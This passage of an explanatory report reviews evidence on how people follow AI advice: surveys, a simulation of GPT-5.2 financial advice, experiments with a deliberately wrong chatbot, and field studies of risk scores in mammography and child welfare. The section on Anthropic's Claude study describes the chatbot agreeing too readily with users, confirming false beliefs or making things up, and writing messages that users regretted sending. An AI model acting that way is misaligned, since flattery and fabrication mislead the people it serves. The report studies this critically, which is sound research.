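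Gallup asked about skipped visits directly, so its 14% is the best of these figures. Raynes and Maese project from it that 14 million American adults skipped a visit, which looks too high. If 25% of adults have used AI for health and 14% of those skipped a visit, that is 3.5% of adults, or between nine and ten million people. The true figure should be lower still, because the 14% applies only to people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days.

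Nobody checked whether the people who stayed at home needed a doctor. Some probably avoided an unnecessary appointment, and others may have been unable to get one. Among people who had used AI for health in the past year and had household incomes below $40,000, 32% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using it. Without a chatbot, they may get no advice at all. However, 11% of recent users surveyed by Gallup said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, a figure that excludes any bad advice they did not recognise.

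The wording of a poll makes a large difference to how much trust people report. In Gallup's survey, 33% of recent users said they trusted AI's health information, and 4% trusted it strongly. In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had asked AI about physical health trusted it to give reliable health information. Gallup's respondents could say that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third did. KFF's 69% combines "a great deal" with "a fair amount", which someone with mild doubts could easily choose.

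A survey for the telehealth company MD Live found that 63% of AI users had followed AI health advice without first confirming it with a professional, according to Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*. That figure could include people who followed only minor advice, such as drinking more water, and MD Live has a commercial interest in people consulting doctors online.

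It helps to ask people about specific acts, because they are more likely to remember stopping a medicine than "following advice", and there is less room to disagree about what counts. naTemat's *17 mln Polaków pyta AI o zdrowie* reports a survey of 1,000 Polish adults that did this. In the previous year, 58% had used AI for health. Of those users, 19.2% had bought an over-the-counter medicine or supplement after a chatbot suggested it, and 8.3% had changed the dose of a medicine or stopped taking it without consulting a doctor. That 8.3% is about one Polish adult in 20.

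### Following advice about money

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account online in April 2026. Of these, 92% did some kind of personal finance task, such as budgeting or managing savings, and 16% of that group used AI to help. Among those AI users, 72% had it summarise or explain information, 61% had it suggest what to do, and 14% gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software.

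Of the people the FCA asked who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% said they had used AI to help. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% of these AI users said they compared the AI's advice with other sources, 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion, and 2% to 6% said they ignored it.

The answers don't show that few people accepted the AI's suggestions or that many checked them carefully. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and most chose neither "followed" nor "ignored". For home insurance, 16% said they followed the suggestion and 4% said they ignored it, so at least 80% said neither. Many of them presumably compared the suggestion with other quotes and then bought something, perhaps the policy the AI suggested. The groups are also small, since all the products together had only 630 respondents.

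The FCA's survey also found that fewer people would use an AI if it had more control over their finances. Some 36% said they would probably or definitely use one that reviews their finances and makes recommendations, compared with 30% for one that acts but asks permission each time and 20% for one that acts alone within limits the customer has set. These products were hypothetical, although personal agents that buy and send things on a user's behalf are already on sale.

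Some people may take more risk than they realise. If a general-purpose chatbot gives bad investment advice, a British customer has no formal route to compensation. Only 40% of respondents knew this. Of those who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed that they could take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, that the firm had to consider it fairly, or both, compared with 21% of all respondents.

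### A simulated lifetime of obedience

Surveys can't establish whether the advice was worth following. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied that question by simulating people who do everything a chatbot tells them.

The researchers first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. They kept the messages of 952 people. They also built a model of economic life from US data on pay, job loss, taxes, life expectancy and investment returns, and ran 1,000 simulated people through it. Each simulated person starts at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90.

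One example is a simulated 26-year-old who earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The program picks messages by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, in this case a 25-year-old earning around $75,000 who wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. It replaces the respondent's age, income and savings with those of the simulated person and sends the edited messages to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model recommends keeping three to six months of essential expenses somewhere safe, investing perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay, and putting $300 to $600 a month in an account for fun.

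A second, smaller model converts this into exact amounts. The simulated person spends $44,378, puts $5,400 into safe assets and puts $12,445 into diversified stock funds. The program then draws the year's job and stock outcomes at random, and the person keeps the job, gets a raise and makes a small gain on the stocks. At 27 the process starts again with the new balances and another respondent's messages, and GPT-5.2 has no memory of its earlier advice.

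The simulated people who lived this way did well by the standards of economic theory. Choukhmane and colleagues reported in a March version of the study that nearly all of them had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, whereas more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, while a third of the real respondents owned none. The simulated people also reduced the share of their wealth in stocks after about 45.

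The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even when they had savings to draw on. Their mix of investments drifted with the market, probably because the advice was mostly about where to put new savings and seldom about moving existing savings. About 30% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests that the advice relied more on rules of thumb than on calculation.

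The model also told people to save a great deal, and the March version measures how much. In a standard economic model, the discount factor is the weight a person gives to next year's spending relative to this year's. It is normally a little below 1 because people prefer to have things sooner. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, the researchers had to set it at 1.044, which means valuing next year's spending more than this year's. The simulated people retired with over $1 million, but they could reasonably have spent part of it when they were younger.

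Results also depended on who wrote the messages. Following the advice given to people who had never used AI for financial guidance led to almost $100,000 less wealth at age 60, a gap of about 6%, according to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. Women's messages led to about 4% less wealth than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into stocks. To find out why, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man" at random. About two-thirds of the gap in diversified stocks came from what men and women wrote, and the other third came from the label alone.

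Choukhmane and colleagues got similar overall results from Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so the findings don't depend on one model. The simulation is good evidence about the quality of the advice, but it assumes that people follow all of it. Real people may accept the advice to buy stocks but skip the duller advice to build an emergency fund first, and then have to sell at a bad time. They could end up worse off than if they had followed none of the advice.

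### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contain

Chat records let researchers study conversations without relying on what people remember. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looks for signs that Claude was displacing people's own judgement.

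The researchers call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to disempowerment. In Anthropic's example, a user fears they have a rare disease because of some common symptoms. The potential for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats.

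A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dimensions. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Software grouped similar cases and summarized them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

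| Dimension | What a severe case involves | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

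Only the first row is about the AI being wrong. The other two are mainly about how much the user delegates, so someone who follows excellent advice on everything could still count as a severe case. The study therefore measures heavy reliance more directly than overreliance.

Severe cases are rare, but their exact rates are uncertain. When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. For distorted beliefs, moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus wrongly rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up roughly a quarter of the severe total. The first filter also discarded about one in ten of the conversations rated moderate or severe, which it should have kept.

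Errors of that size would not erase the differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one dimension (closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's own chart), as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. An average over Claude's traffic therefore greatly understates how often the problem arises when people ask about their private lives.

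In these conversations, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, what to do, or what to write to a partner, and they seldom pushed back on the answer. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and less often by making things up. For actions, the most common pattern was that Claude wrote a complete script, such as a message to a romantic interest that the user appeared to send word for word.

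Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The researchers found signs that a user had acted and regretted it in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. Many of these users had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and came back upset, typically with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

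In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, users rated those with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that the user had acted and regretted it, but stayed above average where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. In Pew Research Center's survey, 95% of people who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure may well include people who got bad answers, since someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to rate it as unhelpful.

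In the same rated sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings. All the data come from one chatbot, Claude, and its users may differ from ChatGPT's much larger user base.

The biggest gap in the chat records is what happened after the last message. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user from one to the next. Anyone who sent a disastrous message and never mentioned it to Claude is missing from the 270, so Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. People who followed good advice and benefited are also missing, and the study did not try to count them. To compare the two groups, researchers have to follow up with people after an AI has advised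 them, as a British trial did.

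## Controlled experiments on following AI advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice differ from people who don't. They may be more worried, more comfortable with technology or less able to pay a professional, and these differences, rather than the advice, may explain how things later go for them. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gets the AI. If the experiment is large enough, the groups will be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in outcomes too big for chance to explain must come from the AI.

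Experimenters can also choose at random whether the advice is right. In ordinary use, an AI may make most of its mistakes on hard cases, which people find hard too, so it is difficult to tell whether the AI's advice or the difficulty of the case caused a person's mistake. With randomly assigned errors, experimenters can compare how people respond to right and wrong advice on the same question. They can use those responses to calculate the two acceptance rates, a and w, in the accuracy formula.

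Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that random assignment works less well when people use a tool repeatedly. Suppose a hospital shows a doctor an alert for a random half of her patients. After a few weeks she may be ignoring the alerts, or she may have learned from them what to look for, which changes how she treats the other half too. Comparing the two halves then no longer shows how she would have done without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, of which only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose starting and ending people's access to the tool at different times, while some people have it throughout and others never get it. This would separate the effect of a first encounter from the effect of getting used to the tool. The experiments on puzzles, personal advice and hiring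 described below each lasted a single session, so they mostly measure first encounters.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest effects of wrong advice, from three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each experiment was preregistered, meaning the hypotheses were recorded in advance. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

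Some participants had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They could open it or ignore it, and type any answer they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. Either way, it sounded confident and gave a short explanation.

In the first study, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of them. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14. Shaw and Nave give the loss as 15 points in their summary.

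In the first of the paper's three studies, participants followed the chatbot's answer on 79.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and they had opened the chat. This figure is easy to misquote as people accepting about 80% of wrong AI answers. Participants left the chat closed on almost half of the puzzles, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where one was available. Across all three studies, participants accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers they had asked for.

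Many of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, because the planted error was the answer people tend to come up with on their own. When the chatbot was wrong, participants followed it on about 42 of every 100 puzzles but made only about 14 more errors per 100 than people working alone. So in perhaps two-thirds of the cases where they followed a wrong answer, they would have failed the puzzle without the chatbot too. Whether all 42 count as overreliance depends on which of the two competing definitions a researcher uses.

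The second study gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The third offered about half of its 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. In both studies, each person also did one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot.

| Group | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot available | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
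|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The last two columns cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. The "about 51%" is the midpoint of the first study's two accuracy figures.

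The time limit lowered people's accuracy by 13 or 14 points, with or without a chatbot. It had no reliable effect on how well they distinguished good answers from bad ones, which they did poorly even with unlimited time. Pay and feedback together helped. People who got both rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave tested the two only in combination, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback may account for much of the improvement, because someone who copies an answer and immediately learns that it was wrong discovers that the chatbot is unreliable. Few people who use AI at work or at home learn of its mistakes that quickly.

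In the first four rows of the table, people did slightly better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone, because alone they were right less than half the time. The people given pay and feedback got 64% right alone, and for them the chatbot's help and harm roughly cancelled out.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their data don't fully support the name, because they counted every followed wrong answer as surrender. Some participants may have worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then seen that the chatbot gave the same answer. Others may have trusted it because chatbots usually get such puzzles right, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Some of the results do support their interpretation. In the first study, people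 who did well on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, as one would expect if they were checking, but the second study found no clear difference. In both studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first study, people with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This is a problem for any review process that relies on reviewers to ask for help when they feel unsure.

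### Advice about health, careers and relationships

The puzzles had right answers, but getting them wrong had almost no consequences. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a trial on advice that people could act on in their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2,302 UK adults, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, using different versions of the chatbot, and the ninth talked about hobbies and interests.

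Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. That figure is less remarkable given that 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions, said the same. Nobody checked what people had done, and those who remembered a pleasant chat may well have said yes even if they hadn't followed the advice. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how many people would have gone to bed earlier or applied for the job without one.

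Luettgau and colleagues varied how strongly they told the chatbot to put safety first, how specific its suggestions were, and whether it had personal information about the user. Only the personal information reliably made a difference, raising the share of users who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Commercial chatbots that remember months of conversations have far more personal information than this study's questionnaire provided, so their effect could be larger.

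More than 60% of people said they followed the advice even when the stakes were high or very high, and they were not reliably less likely to follow it when more was at stake. The researchers used software to rate how consequential each suggested action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and least likely on the most severe ones, where the rate was still 62%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ones between groups, because people chose their own problems and most chose fairly minor ones. A person who brings up a serious problem may also be more willing to act on it.

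The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes on something unpleasant, but the gap had gone by the follow-up. People who said they followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, so perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow suggestions and feel better.

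The trial can't measure overreliance, since almost none of the advice was known to be bad. A filter blocked messages that looked harmful. After reviewing the blocked messages, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Other evidence suggests that people pay some attention to quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted advice with bad justifications. Paying attention to justifications offers limited protection, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible justification, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

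### Recruiters and lenders with a biased assistant

Professionals have experience that the people in these experiments mostly lacked, and employers and regulators count on them to notice when an AI is treating people unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

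The researchers first needed applicants whose true performance they knew, so they had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for doing a job. The same people also played a game that stood in for repaying a loan. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could send back any amount.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used each person's gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. For loans, the generic model was about 92% accurate and the fair one about 85%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data.

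Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair model's grades and a third had the generic model's. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

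The professionals followed the two models at equally low rates. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more with an AI than without one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for the public, reports that the rates were equal but not that they were low. Readers could easily conclude that the professionals were rubber-stamping the AI's choices, but Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion.

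Even so, the biased AI changed who got chosen. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. An AI can therefore have a large overall effect even when reviewers reject its advice almost half the time, if it pushes thousands of decisions slightly in the same direction.

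In this experiment, a recommendation to choose the man could correctly predict who would add up more numbers and still be discriminatory. A professional who overrode a correct prediction to protect the woman would earn less. In interviews afterwards, the 13 participants who volunteered tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Their reluctance to override is understandable, since the experiment rewarded them only for picking good performers.

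### Radiologists and the Swedish mammography trial

Radiologists can reject correct AI advice or accept wrong advice, and experience seems to affect which mistake they are more likely to make. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, summarise earlier research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. They also cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in three hospital departments. In two of them, radiologists stopped considering the AI's opinion because reconciling it with their own was so demanding. If these patterns are general, a hospital that gives everyone the same tool may be putting its junior doctors at risk of overreliance while its senior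 doctors get little benefit.

In a large Swedish trial, AI software also determined how much human attention each mammogram got. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists to sustain this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual two readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

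In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. The choice between one reader and two was automated, but a person still examined every mammogram.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group screened without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research. AI reduced reading work by 44% with no significant increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller gap, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, which was just short of statistical significance.

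Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is about 82 women compared with 93. The difference was small enough to be chance, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a 12% reduction due to AI. The trial met its aim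 of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but weak evidence about how radiologists responded to the software. They may have found more cancers because the software pointed them out, because the second reader could concentrate on the riskiest mammograms, or both. The results also do not show how often radiologists dismissed a correct warning or took less care after seeing a low score.

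Radiologists who relaxed when reading low-scoring mammograms could miss cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the software version used in the Swedish trial gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. Under the Swedish rule, the other 12.9% would go to a single radiologist, with a score suggesting that cancer was unlikely. A newer version gives a score of 10 to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers. With that version, fewer cancers would depend on a single reader, but that reader would have more reason to expect nothing in low-scoring mammograms.

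### Whether people and AI do better together

In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. It is harder for a person and an AI together to beat the better of the two working alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wang and Baiocchi, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Those experiments predate today's models, and the average covers very different tasks.

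The more recent experiments gave mixed results on this test. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 50% for the chatbot and 46% for people alone. In the third study, people who received pay and feedback did no better with the chatbot than without it. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned less than they would have by always following the AI.

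Results from breast screening are more encouraging. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. One radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found about 2% fewer. The margins of error overlap, so the AI alone might have done as well as the radiologist with AI. In a study in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The review pools these two studies with the Swedish trial but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions, and the same caution applies to any single average for "humans plus AI".

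A capable AI may also fail to help because of how people talk to it. In a large study reported by the University of Oxford, members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did no better than people using traditional methods, even though the models do very well on standard tests of medical knowledge. Exam questions contain all the relevant facts, but patients have to work out which symptoms to mention and then understand the reply, so they can make a poor decision even if they are willing to follow good advice.

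### Planted errors and tools that are usually right

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and few organisations would keep a tool that inaccurate. If the people in the first study had responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved an estimated 69% of the puzzles, up from 46% on their own. Copying its answer every time would have given them 95%. Most of the shortfall would come from people who never opened the chat, and only about two puzzles in 100 would involve someone following a wrong answer.

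But people would probably respond differently. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of 181 professional recruiters, argues that a more accurate AI gives people less reason to try, so they can do worse with a better algorithm than with a poor one. In the formula, w would rise with p. The omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, where the aid was usually right, are consistent with this argument. Neither result shows how people behave when a tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

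Reliance can also fall when a tool is always right. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate, and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's opinion against their own. When the AI gave no advice on some decisions, chosen at random, self-rated experts accepted more of the advice they did receive, while people with less confidence in their knowledge tended to accept less. An experiment that only measures responses to planted errors would not detect this kind of decline.

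The type of error also matters. In the puzzles, the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway, which made it especially hard to spot. A tool that made stranger mistakes would probably mislead fewer people. On the other hand, anyone who suspected the chatbot could check a puzzle with a little arithmetic. A lender can't check a repayment prediction that way, and a radiologist may not learn for two years that a mammogram showed the start of a cancer. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the effect and doesn't claim that they show how people use AI in everyday life.

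Researchers plant errors partly because natural ones are rare. If a tool is right 99% of the time, 1,000 cases will contain only about ten errors, too few for a reliable estimate of how often people catch them. The Swedish trial needed more than 100,000 women to compare a few hundred cancers, and its results still didn't show whether AI reduced the number that screening missed. A hospital could instead insert an occasional wrong AI reading into a radiologist's normal work, at close to the real error rate, but only if someone corrected each one before it affected a patient.

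## Field studies of officials who can overrule a risk score

Researchers could not show false scores to officials who are deciding whether a child is in danger, but they can choose at random which cases come with a score, or use a software fault or a quirk of office routine that has a similar effect. They have done both in child welfare, where several American counties use scores like Allegheny County's. Studies of judges and employment caseworkers instead rely on the fact that cases reach these officials more or less at random, so differences in results between officials mostly reflect their decisions and not the people they saw.

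### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence about what happens to children comes from a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which Grimon and Mills (2026) describe in *Better Together?* The county sends most reports of abuse or neglect to teams of about five social workers, who meet on weekday mornings and decide together which families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, software randomly selected half of the households, and teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in those households only. The trial covered 4,681 children.

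The score estimates how likely the county is to place a child in foster care within two years, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child welfare. It does not use the new allegation, which the team has just heard someone read aloud.

Consulting the score was voluntary. Teams wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it, and they probably consulted it more often than that, because some will have looked at it without writing it down.

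Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the injury result is only suggestive. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect also fell, with slightly stronger statistical support.

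In January 2025, Grimon and Mills estimated that injuries fell by 29%. Their estimate is now lower, so older summaries of the trial overstate the fall. They have also corrected a statistical error that made a narrowing of the differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others look highly significant. The estimates still suggest that the differences narrowed, but they are too imprecise to rule out no change.

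Teams with the score investigated no more families than teams without it, and they were no more likely to investigate families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than those whom teams without the score decided not to investigate. Among the children they did investigate, about 11% were found to have an injury, compared with 6% for teams without the score. An analyst who only counted how often decisions matched the score would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

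The teams' notes offer a partial explanation. Teams were somewhat more likely to mention siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new when they could see a score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a long case history, which left more time to consider what had changed. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty. But the trial can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted teams to think harder about the family's history.

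Grimon and Mills estimated that teams with the score did slightly better than the county would have done by automatically investigating the highest-scoring children. State law made it impossible to test this directly, so they used the families whose teams saw no score. They ranked those children by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%, the same share as in reality. Teams had in fact investigated some children outside that top 30%, and the researchers assumed that these children would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. The result held despite this assumption, for any realistic benefit from a visit.

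The difference was well within the margin of error, so the paper's statement that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is too strong when it comes to harm. The trial better supports the narrower conclusion that a rule forcing teams to investigate every top score would have added little. Children who scored 20 and were not investigated went on to suffer far more harm than average when teams lacked the tool, but only slightly more when teams had it, because those teams were already picking out the children in most danger.

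### Other counties, smaller or different effects

In a newer trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities widened. These supervisors acted more on the score than the Colorado teams did, and children still seem to have benefited. Reports are a weaker measure of harm than injuries, though, because a report depends on someone noticing a problem and calling.

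The effects of a score may also wear off. In a large county in the western United States, the case management system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this limitation to compare about 130,000 decisions. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and handled more of their investigations less intrusively. Both effects were small and faded after the first few months. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool in the Colorado trial, so she had no obvious reason to play down the effects.

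### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

None of these studies separates good scores from bad ones, but a fault in Allegheny County's software made it possible to do so. For a time after the tool's launch, live database searches sometimes returned zeros where a family's records held real information, and the software showed call screeners scores calculated from the faulty data. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener saw and the decision the screener made.

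Screeners treated families with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the score blindly. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

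Screeners investigated 66% of the reports that the software labelled for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it labelled by mistake. So they overrode the label more often when it was wrong, though they still followed most of the mistaken labels.

In a fuller study with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova accounted for the type of allegation, the time of year and the individual screener. They again found that screeners avoided errors of omission when the score was too low. The evidence on errors of commission was less reassuring. Screeners seemed to investigate wrongly labelled families more often than similar families without the label, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to any help for the family. Only 41 reports were labelled by mistake, too few to be sure. Screeners may well have overridden false labels more often than true ones and still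 been swayed by them.

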